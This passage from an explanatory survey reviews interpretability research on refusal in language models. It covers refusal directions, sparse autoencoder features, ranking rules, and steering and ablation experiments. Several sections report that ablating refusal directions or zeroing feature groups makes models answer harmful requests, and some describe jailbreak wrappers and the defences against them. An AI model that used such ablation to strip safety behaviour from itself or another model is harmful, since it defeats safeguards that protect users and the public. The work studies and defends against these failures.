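| Safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Help with crimes | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

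After ablation, refusal rates fell almost to zero for requests for hate speech and help with crimes, but stayed between roughly 0.3 and 0.5 for most non-safety requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that these non-safety refusals rely on additional components. Gemma's results support this conclusion well because it refused all of these prompts before ablation. The results for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because those models may not have refused all of the prompts to begin with. Llama also still refused 43% of CoCoNot's safety requests, so ablation didn't cleanly separate safety refusals from other refusals.

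In another test, they ablated each of the 11 directions on a mixed set of prompts that the model normally refused. Most had little effect, and in Gemma, ten of the 11 stopped fewer than 5% of refusals. One of those ten, the direction for general safety prompts from WildGuardMix, stopped 1.8%, but a direction from a different selection of 32 harmful and 32 harmless WildGuardMix prompts stopped 75.8%. Two samples from the same dataset can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether "the" refusal direction is necessary for refusal.

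Joad and colleagues argue that a direction built from a mixture of all 11 groups transfers much better, which would suggest that all kinds of refusal share a component. They report in their main table that this mixed direction stops 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. However, the appendix lists those same three numbers under other ways of choosing prompts, and the Qwen figure is for a direction built from WildGuardMix alone. When the researchers took equal numbers of prompts from each group, three at a time, the resulting directions stopped an average of 35.0%, 37.9% and 45.8% of refusals in the three models over five samples. That is still better than most of the individual directions, but it is weaker evidence for a shared component than the figures in the main table would be.

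### How one direction and many can both be right

Geometry explains much of the contrast between steering and ablation. Suppose again that only r̂ = (1, 0) controls refusal, and that a researcher has found d̂ = (0.5, 0.87), which has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. Adding six units of d̂ moves an activation by about (3, 5.2), which is as far along r̂ as adding three units of r̂ itself. A larger coefficient can easily make up for the weaker overlap in steering, but ablation has no coefficient to increase. Removing d̂ from the activation (3, 0) leaves about (2.25, −1.3), so three quarters of the component along r̂ remains. In general, if the similarity is c, ablation removes a share c² of that component. This is why many different directions can make a model refuse when added, but ablating a direction can stop refusal only if it is close to the controlling one.

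On this account, the 11 directions have similar steering effects because each partly overlaps with whatever controls refusal, while the rest of each direction would influence the refusal's wording and stated reason. Joad and colleagues reach a similar view from sparse features, many of which are common to the different kinds of refusal. They are also more cautious about causes than Arditi and colleagues, and say that their interventions test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not whether refusal normally works through it.

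The independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues don't fit this picture as easily, because ablating the difference in means leaves them intact. They make more sense if refusal depends on several components at once. A model might need one component to detect that a request is harmful and another to turn this into a refusal, so removing either would make it answer. The original ablation experiment would have had the same result, since it shows the effect of removing one component but not how many others refusal needs.

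Computing a vector from plainly harmful requests and Alpaca instructions does not show what makes a model decline an incomplete question. Arditi and colleagues tested whether one vector per model is enough to switch refusals of plainly harmful requests on and off, and the phrase "a single direction" is accurate for that test. A sharper test of the common component would subtract from each of the 11 directions the part they all share, then steer with what remains. If the models still refused, the directions would have to be acting through something other than a single shared component.

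## Choosing sparse features linked to refusal

An SAE can break a refusal direction into smaller parts, but it has tens of thousands of features in every layer it covers, and most of them have nothing to do with refusal. Researchers therefore rank the features by some rule and test the top few. Different rules can pick quite different features. The result also depends on the SAE's training text and even on its random seed.

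### Ranking features by activity

A common rule applies the difference in means to feature strengths instead of whole activations:

dⱼ = mean of aⱼ over harmful prompts − mean of aⱼ over harmless prompts

This number has a direct connection to the refusal direction. If the difference in means uses the SAE's reconstructions in place of the real activations, the decoder's constant cancels and leaves:

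rebuilt r = d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + … + dₘvₘ

When every vⱼ has length one, dⱼ is how much feature j contributes to the rebuilt direction. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a 2026 paper on tracing behaviour to training data, uses this rule with a fixed cutoff. In an SAE for Llama-3.2-3B, 75 features differed in activation by more than 0.1 between harmful and harmless prompts, and only 25 of them were more active on the harmful prompts.

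Joad and colleagues instead compare each feature's firing rate, the share of prompts on which it is active at all. They subtract the rate on harmless, answered prompts from the rate on harmful, refused ones and keep the ten features with the largest difference. Using fewer features made their steering results unstable, and using more added noise.

Ranking features by difference in mean activation and by difference in firing rate can give opposite orders. In an invented example with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, feature A is active at strength 1 on 90 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones. Feature B is active at strength 60 on two harmful prompts and no others. Feature C is active on every prompt, at strength 5 on harmful ones and 1 on harmless ones. The differences in mean activation are 0.8 for A, 1.2 for B and 4 for C, so C ranks first and A last. The differences in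 firing rate are 0.8, 0.02 and 0, so A ranks first and C last, even though C's activation strength separates the two groups perfectly.

Features like B are a practical problem. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. They found that ranking by intensity selects features with extreme activations on one or two prompts, while ranking by raw frequency selects general-purpose features that are active on nearly everything. Their remedy combines the two measures and then re-ranks the surviving features by Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the typical spread within each group. Over all the prompts in the example, d is about 2.7 for A but only 0.2 for B. (Swain and Dutta average only over prompts on which a feature is active, so they also require a minimum number of such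 prompts.)

They also point out that rules based on activity miss suppressed features, which the prompt would activate if other features weren't inhibiting them. A suppressed feature looks the same as one unrelated to the prompt. Their own filter only partly addresses this, because it still requires a feature to be active on some refused prompts.

Like a linear probe, a ranking by activity can also pick up differences between the two groups of prompts that are unrelated to refusal. Better comparison groups help filter these out. The steering method in *REINS* (2026) finds features that are active while a model writes a refusal, then compares them with two other sets of activations to remove features that belong to the assistant's general manner of answering and features that are also active when the model gives an unsafe answer.

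He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Qwen3 models for a refusal feature using only one example, a request for help with hacking followed by a stock refusal. They kept features that were active on at least five tokens of the refusal and chose the one that worked best in steering. A feature found this way might be specific to hacking or to the phrase "I'm sorry". In Qwen3-4B, amplifying the chosen feature raised refusal of XSTest's unsafe prompts from 68.5% to 95.0%, but refusal of harmful prompts from WildGuard, another safety dataset, rose only from 40.5% to 54.9%. The researchers suggest that the feature transfers unevenly.

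### Ranking features by direction

Researchers who already have a refusal direction r can rank features by the cosine similarity between vⱼ and r. This compares r with what each feature adds to the residual stream when active. It doesn't measure whether the feature is ever active on harmful requests, so a high-ranking feature may not contribute to ordinary refusals.

The rule can also miss features that affect refusal indirectly. Suppose a feature responds to mentions of weapons, and its direction has zero cosine similarity with r. When this feature is active, a later layer might add a large component along r. Suppressing the feature would then reduce refusal. Flaws in r also affect the ranking. If r partly reflects the difference in style between AdvBench and Alpaca, style features will rank highly too.

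### Attribution patching

The most direct way to find out whether a feature matters is to change it and look at the output. In activation patching, researchers run a harmful prompt, replace one internal value with the value from a harmless prompt, and let the model continue. To measure the effect, Yeo and colleagues use the difference between two probabilities:

m = P(first token of a compliant answer) − P(first token of a refusal)

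If m rises after the replacement, the original value was contributing to refusal. But each feature needs its own run, which is impractical for a whole dictionary. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, the rate at which m changes as a feature's strength changes:

effect of feature j ≈ (aⱼ′ − aⱼ) × ∂m/∂aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the feature's strength on the harmful prompt and aⱼ′ is its replacement value. If the strength would fall from 6 to 1 and the gradient is −0.04, the estimated effect is −5 × −0.04 = 0.2. In its basic form, the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are.

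The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the feature's strength. When a model is almost certain to refuse, a small change in one feature hardly alters the probabilities, so the gradient can be close to zero even for an important feature. Yeo and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the gradient over ten points between the two strengths.

Another problem is that m concerns only the first token of the answer, which averaging can't fix. A feature can make "I" less likely as the first token without making the model more likely to help, and a feature that shapes the rest of the refusal may barely affect the first token.

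Patching also requires two prompts whose tokens line up, such as requests for the steps to build a bomb and to build a cake. Harmful-request datasets rarely contain such pairs. Yeo and colleagues instead run the same harmful prompt twice, once normally and once with the refusal direction removed, and take the replacement values from the altered run. Their attribution scores therefore also depend on the refusal direction.

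### How Yeo and colleagues combine the rules

Their full method first uses cosine similarity to select the ten features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that align most closely with the refusal direction. They then run attribution patching on only these features, average each feature's estimated effect over the prompt's tokens, and keep the 20 features with the largest averages. In Llama, this reduces about a million features across 32 layers to 320 and then to 20.

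The restriction was introduced because, without it, the top features from attribution patching in Gemma often concerned creativity or programming syntax, which have no obvious connection with harm or refusal. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the method's dependence on two output tokens. A feature for creative writing might well make one opening word more likely than another, whatever the request.

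They took ten features from each layer, rather than the most aligned features overall, to keep features that act indirectly through later layers. Even the features they classified as most closely tied to refusal had an average cosine similarity of only 0.23 with the refusal direction.

Yeo and colleagues compared the rules by multiplying the chosen features' strengths by a negative number while each model answered 100 requests each from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, then counting the harmful answers. The combined rule found effective features in both Llama and Gemma. Cosine similarity alone, applied across all layers at once, worked on Llama but failed on Gemma, probably because it favoured layers near the source of the refusal direction. Attribution patching alone did much worse. All the rules tended to do better on Llama, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to differences between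 the two collections of SAEs.

They also measured side effects. The table shows each model's loss on answers to Alpaca instructions, where a lower loss means the model predicted the text better. It also shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and ARC-Challenge, a science test.

| Intervention | Alpaca loss, Gemma | Alpaca loss, Llama | Maths, Gemma | Maths, Llama | Science, Gemma | Science, Llama |
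|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.291 | 0.145 | 62.2 | 83.7 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Removing the refusal direction | 0.337 | 0.150 | 59.8 | 84.4 | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| Features by cosine similarity | 0.321 | 0.215 | 57.6 | 84.3 | 72.1 | 77.8 |
| Features by difference in mean activation | 1.012 | 0.251 | 23.2 | 82.8 | 63.1 | 78.9 |
| Features by attribution patching | 0.353 | 0.219 | 60.0 | 85.5 | 73.8 | 79.2 |
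| Features by the combined rule | 0.310 | 0.224 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

When Yeo and colleagues chose features by difference in mean activation, Gemma's accuracy in mathematics fell from 62.2% to 23.2%. They used each feature's highest activation in the prompt because averaging over tokens worked even worse. Using the maximum makes the ranking more sensitive to isolated extreme values.

The paper states that the combined rule caused the smallest loss of accuracy on every test except the science test in Llama. The table doesn't support this, since attribution patching alone kept accuracy higher in three of the four tests. But this is only weak evidence in favour of attribution patching, because it was also far worse at changing refusal, and intervening on irrelevant features may have little effect on either accuracy or refusal.

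A larger caveat is that Yeo and colleagues computed the refusal direction on the evaluation prompts themselves and selected a separate set of 20 features for each prompt. They say they wanted to find the method that best identifies a small causal set, not to test generalisation. The comparison between rules is still reasonably fair, because every rule had the same advantage. But the scores show only that each prompt has some small set of features that can disrupt refusal, not that 20 features chosen in advance would work on new requests, as people would normally expect of "refusal features". Yeo and colleagues test generalisation separately, with a classifier trained on such features.

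Yeo and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping so few features may omit relevant ones, and that the search can only be as good as the refusal direction it starts from. If a model has several independent refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues report, a search near one of them could miss features related to the others.

### Training on web text or on chats

A ranking rule can select only from the features that an SAE contains. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) encountered this limit in an interim report, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers also put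 the Pile texts inside Qwen's chat template, so the two SAEs differed only in the text they were trained on.

Both SAEs were acceptable by ordinary measures. The chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations on chats and 74% on web text, while the web-text SAE explained 75% and 81%. The two SAEs differed much more in how they represented refusal, which these averages did not show.

Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then tried to rebuild it from a few features. They ranked the features by the size of dⱼ and used linear regression to fit weights for the top few. A single feature from the chat SAE approximated the direction better than 32 features from the web-text SAE.

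They also interpreted the three features with the largest dⱼ in each SAE by reading the chat texts that activated them most. Features with positive coefficients are more active on harmful prompts, and those with negative coefficients are more active on harmless ones.

| SAE | Coefficient dⱼ | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1.55 | template tokens after a harmful request, just before a refusal |
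| Chats | 0.92 | the same, often after requests with sexual content |
| Chats | −0.79 | template tokens after a harmless instruction |
| Web text | 1.18 | template tokens, but often after an answer instead of a request |
| Web text | 0.99 | line breaks and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | −0.84 | template tokens after a harmless instruction |

The chat features make the refusal direction fairly easy to interpret, since two are for harmful requests and one is for harmless ones. The first two web-text features don't obviously concern refusal. The chemistry feature may have scored highly because some harmful requests are about explosives or drugs, but that is a guess. Kissane and colleagues describe their interpretations as shallow and possibly flawed.

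In the chat SAE, the feature with the largest dⱼ is also the one most closely aligned with the refusal direction. In the web-text SAE, the most aligned feature isn't among the top three by dⱼ. That feature activates on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so Kissane and colleagues think it represents references to harm in general. They suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text to take up one of the SAE's limited number of features, whereas general references to harm are common enough.

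They then ablated the most aligned feature of each SAE while the model answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Ablating the chat SAE's feature reduced refusal more than ablating the web-text SAE's feature, and slightly more than ablating the refusal direction itself. They scored only whether the model refused, not safety or general ability, though they read some of the answers to check that the model still worked. A model this small often gives incompetent answers to harmful requests anyway.

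Two more SAEs, trained on the base version of Qwen before chat training, helped separate the effect of the data from that of the model. An SAE trained on the base model using chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model using web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

These results come from one very small model, one type of SAE and one training run per dataset, all of which Kissane and colleagues list as limitations. A larger model provides some support. Yeo and colleagues used public SAEs trained on base models, and continued training five of the Gemma SAEs on chats. This raised the cosine similarity between the real refusal direction and its SAE reconstruction from 0.86 to 0.98.

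### Feature drift

SAEs trained on base models are useful for studying refusal, even though base models don't reliably refuse. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that this is only partly because chat training changes the activations very little. They ran the base and chat versions of six models on identical text. Depending on the layer, the two versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens. Base-model SAEs still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well on these tokens, with an error of 0.3 to 0.7 times the distance between the base and chat activations.

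Galichin and colleagues explain this by feature drift, in which chat training mostly keeps the available features but changes when and how strongly they are active. To measure it, they divide the number of features active in both versions of the model by the number active in either. If each version has 100 active features on a token and they share 30, the ratio is 30/170, or 0.18. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 on tokens where the versions diverged. Some change in the active features was to be expected, since these tokens were selected for their differences.

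In a more informative case study on Gemma-2-2B, they used a single SAE, trained on the base model with web text, to analyse both the base and chat models. For each model, they ranked the features by the difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless prompts. The two lists of 64 features had only five in common, so most of the features that marked harmful requests differed between the two models.

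They then combined each list into the best approximation of the chat model's refusal direction. The approximation from the chat model's 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, and the one from the base model's features had 0.34. Ablating the chat-feature approximation lowered the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench from 100% to about 10%, as low as ablating the refusal direction itself. Ablating the base-feature approximation lowered it to about 70%. When they added the vectors to harmless prompts, the refusal rate was about 50% with the chat features and under 5% with the base features.

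A vector with a similarity of 0.51 works surprisingly well, given that ablating it should remove only about a quarter of the component along the refusal direction (0.51² = 0.26). Perhaps much of the refusal direction reflects differences between the two prompt sets that don't affect refusal, and the 64 features capture the part that does. Or the approximation might act through another of the several directions that can control refusal.

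The result supports the view that chat training reuses existing features for refusal, but it doesn't rule out that training also adds new ones. A base-model SAE can describe a chat model only with base-model features, and anything else ends up in the error term. The 64 features leave 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and a new feature could account for some of it. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that feature drift doesn't explain everything, and they cite work that searched directly for new features and reported finding some.

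### The effect of the random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same model and text with the same settings can learn different dictionaries, because training starts from random weights that depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, and called the feature shared if the encoder weights and the decoder directions both gave the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

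For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features each. In Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared between SAEs with 32,000 features. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. ReLU SAEs also overlapped more than SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active.

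Unmatched features weren't necessarily noise. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. So a clear interpretation doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't list the features the model "truly" uses.

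*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The team trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Those that recurred accounted for most of the SAEs' performance in reconstructing activations and predicting the next token. The unstable features had little effect individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, much as two different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

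Neither study examined refusal, so it isn't known whether refusal features are among the stable ones. If the pattern in GPT-2 holds for chat models, their large effects on behaviour suggest that they are. But Kissane and colleagues found their single chat feature in one training run, and a run with another seed might have split its role among several features.

This evidence therefore doesn't support calling any one feature "the" refusal feature. Each feature belongs to a particular SAE, and whether a ranking rule selects it depends on the prompts and the tokens at which researchers read the activations. An intervention can show that changing the feature changes refusal in that model, but not that the feature is a single unit in the model's computation. Comparing the effects of groups of features, or the regions of activation space they cover, is safer than expecting the same individual features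 to reappear.

Agreement between the layers of one SAE collection is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the SAEs may share a seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Both Yeo and colleagues and Joad and colleagues used this collection for Gemma.

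## Amplifying and suppressing sparse features

After a ranking rule produces a shortlist of sparse features, researchers change those features while the model runs and check whether it refuses more or less. They have raised refusal by amplifying a single feature and lowered it by removing groups of features. Showing that the effect is specific to the chosen features is harder.

### Changing a feature's strength

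Researchers can change a feature's strength aⱼ in several ways. Clamping sets it to the same value at every token. Scaling multiplies it by a constant, and zeroing, the usual way to ablate a feature, sets it to 0. Some methods add a constant to it. Scaling and zeroing have no effect at tokens where the feature is inactive, whereas clamping to a positive value makes the feature active at every token.

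The altered strengths then have to go back into the model. If the decoder simply rebuilds the activation from them, the model also loses everything that the SAE failed to capture. The usual solution is to record the reconstruction error, x − x̂, before the change and add it back afterwards:

x′ = (a₁′v₁ + a₂′v₂ + … + aₘ′vₘ + c) + (x − x̂)

The decoder's constant and all the unchanged features cancel, which leaves:

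x′ = x + (a₁′ − a₁)v₁ + … + (aₘ′ − aₘ)vₘ

Changing a feature then adds a multiple of its direction to the original activation. If no feature changes, the activation stays exactly as it was.

In the earlier SAE example, the activation was (3, 4.2) and the only active feature had direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. The SAE reconstructed the activation as (3, 4), leaving an error of (0, 0.2). With the error added back, zeroing the feature gives (0, 0.2), and clamping it to 12 adds 7 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original activation, giving (7.2, 9.8). Without the error, the model would receive (3, 4) instead of (3, 4.2) even if no feature were changed. Real SAEs have much larger errors, and a researcher who left them out could attribute an effect of poor reconstruction to a feature.

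Joad and colleagues give a formula for ablating features that omits the SAE's reconstruction error. An experiment that uses this formula needs a comparison run in which the SAE reconstructs the activation but no feature is changed, to separate the effect of the ablation from the effect of omitting the error. Joad and colleagues avoid this problem in their steering experiments by adding feature directions directly to the residual stream.

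Keeping the error also has a disadvantage, because any part of it that drives refusal survives the ablation. If ablating the feature doesn't reduce refusal, the model's refusal may still depend on the concept the feature represents.

### One amplified feature and its costs

In an early experiment, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the activations after the sixth layer. To find candidate refusal features, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and collected the features, fewer than 100, that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal.

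O'Brien and colleagues then clamped the candidate features to 12 while the model answered 250 questions from WildGuard. At least five features raised refusal, but others from the same answer did not. The ineffective features are a useful control because they were also active during a refusal and were clamped in the same way. The researchers kept the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect, added the error back each time, and compared two clamp values against a system prompt that told the model to consider safety.

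| Measure | No steering | Safety system prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 90.5% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Successful jailbreaks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
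| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

A feature found in a single refusal about a petrol bomb made the model refuse many other kinds of harmful request. The multi-turn jailbreak test is more independent evidence, because O'Brien and colleagues also used WildGuard to choose the feature and its strength. But the system prompt did slightly better than the feature on that test, and it caused almost no loss in knowledge or mathematics.

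Over-refusal doesn't explain the surprising loss of general ability, since O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers to the knowledge and mathematics tests. On MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%, the steered model chose option C far too often.

O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature related to Western philosophy, which they had found in the same Molotov refusal, to test whether the damage was specific to refusal. This could reduce accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature did, and one answer contained the false claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from amplifying a feature at every token, whatever the feature represents. They don't offer a mechanism. One possibility is that a strong feature in the middle of a maths problem, where it would normally be inactive, interferes with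 the features the model needs there.

They found a similar trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. Refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell from about 68% to 59%. Refusal of safe XSTest prompts reportedly rose from 8.0% to 60.65%, but the table also lists 60.65% for accuracy in mathematics, so one of the two may be a copying error.

### Dormant features and redundancy

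Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for groups of features whose removal makes Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B answer a harmful request. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they took the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction and enlarged the group until zeroing it produced a harmful answer. They then discarded features that hardly affected the probability of "I" as the first word, and finally looked for others that interact with those they kept. They added the reconstruction error back and scored full answers with the HarmBench classifier.

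Removing the pruned groups of features made Gemma give harmful answers to 33% of the prompts and Llama to 70%. Without intervention, Gemma apparently answered only 4 of the 861 prompts and Llama only 71. Across all prompts, the groups contained 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama.

Many of these features (1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama) were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. Zeroing an inactive feature should change nothing, but when Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the set to be zeroed, the number of harmful answers fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. They conclude that zeroing the active features activates some of the inactive ones, which then restore the refusal. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

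This kind of redundancy can mislead anyone who tests features one at a time. Suppose a model refuses whenever feature A or feature B is active, and B switches on only when A is off. Removing A activates B, so the model still refuses, and removing B alone changes nothing because it was already inactive. Neither feature appears to matter, but removing both stops the refusal.

The Llama results make it less certain that the dormant features are backups for refusal. After the ablation, 74% of them became active on special tokens, and about 97% of those were active on the token that begins every text. This token comes before the request, so without an intervention its activation is the same for every request. Features that become active there can't be detecting harm in the request and may be reacting to damage that the ablation does to that token.

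The evidence is better for Gemma, where the dormant features activated on a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues amplified them at the opening marker, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher strengths refused to discuss it. The same test in Llama produced only garbled sentences with an occasional "no".

To find interacting features, the team used a factorization machine, which predicts whether a prompt is harmful from individual features and pairs of features:

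ŷ = w₀ + Σ wᵢaᵢ + Σ ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩aᵢaⱼ

The last sum in the factorization machine covers every pair of features, and each feature has a short learned vector uᵢ. Features whose vectors resemble those of the known group are candidates. With the dormant features left out, adding these candidates raised the rate of harmful answers from 12% to 31% in Gemma and from 43% to 57% in Llama. A linear probe's highest-weighted features worked on only 101 prompts in Llama, which Prakash and colleagues take as evidence that refusal features interact non-linearly. But the comparison doesn't isolate non-linearity, because only the factorization machine's features were selected for their similarity to ones already known to work.

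As a control, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen active features for each prompt. This produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma, so general damage from zeroing can't explain the main result. But the team, like Yeo and colleagues, had searched for a separate group of features for each prompt, which gave those groups an advantage over the random ones.

### A shared core with style and domain features

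Joad and colleagues tested whether their 11 kinds of refusal use the same sparse features. For each kind, they averaged the directions of the ten top-ranked features and added a multiple of this average to the activations. They tested this steering on the same 200 prompts they had used for their refusal directions. The models refuse half of these prompts without steering.

In Gemma 2 9B, the feature sets raised refusal to at least 71% on the harmful prompts and 65% on the harmless ones, and often to 100%. The results for Llama were less regular. For example, features for help with crimes raised refusal to 98% on harmless prompts but only 59% on harmful ones. Ten of the 11 sets ended with more refusals on harmless prompts than on harmful ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that every set amplifies the same general tendency to refuse. The paper lists the model as Llama-3 and the SAE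 as one for Llama-3.1, which could matter, although Joad and colleagues state that the SAE matches the model.

Joad and colleagues report that random sets of ten features had much weaker effects than refusal features, and that these effects did not increase steadily with steering strength. Part of the difference could come from the length of the averaged vectors. The average of ten perpendicular unit vectors has length 1/√10, or 0.32, whereas the average of ten unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to one another has length 0.61. The paper's formula doesn't rescale the average, so if refusal features have similar directions, the random sets would have moved the activations less. The paper also lists random unit vectors as a control, which don't have this problem.

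They then compared the top-ranked features across the kinds of refusal. A small core of features appeared for every kind, including some they describe as responding to harmful requests, prohibited content and disinformation. Many others appeared for only one or a few kinds. Some of these related to style, such as a brief statement that the model doesn't understand, and others to a domain, such as legal disclaimers in professional advice.

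Joad and colleagues use this structure to explain why different directions all increase refusal but produce different wording and stated reasons. The explanation is plausible, but the steering experiments used each kind's top ten features together, so they don't show that the core controls whether the model refuses and the other features control how it refuses. Most of the kinds also share a pool of harmless prompts, so a feature that happens to be inactive on those prompts could enter the core even if it has little to do with refusal.

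Feature descriptions are also uncertain. A language model labeled several shared features as harm-related when given examples from SORRY-Bench, but as related to the model's abilities when given examples from CoCoNot. Prakash and colleagues asked people to assign features to harm categories using the features' descriptions and the texts that activated them most. These assignments matched categories based on the features' activity on harmful prompts only 13.4% of the time.

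### Comparing a request with and without its wrapper

Most of these methods select features by comparing different prompts, which vary in topic and style. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, instead compare a harmful request with itself. Their method, CC-Delta, runs the request alone and again inside a jailbreak wrapper, then reads each feature on the tokens of the request only:

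d = mean strength in the plain request − mean strength on the same tokens inside the wrapper

The harmful words are identical in both runs, so any difference must come from the surrounding text. Assogba and colleagues discard features that differ in more than 95% of the pairs, because they suspect these changes reflect templates or style. They use a statistical test to keep features that shift consistently in one direction, then rank them by the median shift divided by its standard deviation.

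While the model answers, CC-Delta moves the selected features back towards their values in the plain request. If a feature averages 2 in plain requests and 0.5 in wrapped ones, the difference is 1.5, so a multiplier of 0.6 adds 0.9 to the feature's strength at each token. The method then decodes the features and adds back the reconstruction error.

CC-Delta was trained on 2,020 pairs from five wrapper attacks and tested with 12 attacks on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The out-of-distribution tests covered another wrapper and six attacks that rewrite the request. CC-Delta can't learn from rewritten requests because they contain no tokens to match with the original request, but the features it learned from wrappers also reduced harmful answers to rewritten requests.

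Assogba and colleagues compared CC-Delta with dense steering, which adds the mean difference between whole activations. They measured safety with StrongREJECT, and general ability with MMLU, IFEval (a test of instruction-following) and fluency ratings. CC-Delta gave a better balance of safety and ability in all four models, with the largest advantage on unfamiliar attacks against Llama. It preserved ability better than dense steering in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and tied in the other. In three of the models, CC-Delta could match the safety of latent adversarial training, which changes the model's weights, only with a larger loss of ability.

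The main drawback was a drop in instruction-following, roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. Knowledge scores hardly changed in most models. These results are much better than those O'Brien and colleagues got by clamping one feature. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier methods failed because they used only a handful of features. CC-Delta often needed tens or hundreds. But the experiments also used different models, SAEs and selection rules, so the number of features may not fully explain the difference.

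The selection method mattered in tests on Llama. When Assogba and colleagues averaged over the whole prompt instead of the matching tokens, the model lost more ability for the same gain in safety. When they also dropped the statistical filtering and ranking, the model's general ability collapsed despite a high safety score, so that score alone would have been misleading. None of the three ability tests focuses on harmless prompts that seem harmful, so they could miss an increase in over-refusal. The researchers also didn't test attacks designed to defeat the defence.

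### Controlling harm and refusal separately

*REINS* is based on the idea that adding a refusal signal may not be enough if the features that support a harmful answer remain active. For each prompt, the method lets the model begin its answer without intervention and uses gradients to find the features that most support this opening. The model then restarts its answer with those features set to zero throughout. The method also strengthens a fixed set of refusal features at the first few tokens.

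The researchers tested it on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has no chat training, using GUISE, a set of 900 disguised harmful requests. They had developed the requests against the same model and revised those that failed to produce harmful answers, which partly explains the model's high initial rate of harmful answers.

| Intervention | Harmful answers | Explicit refusals | Other safe answers | Broken output |
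|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Random sparse features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Refusal features, after O'Brien and colleagues | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| Features correlated with refusal | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| Harm and refusal features | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |

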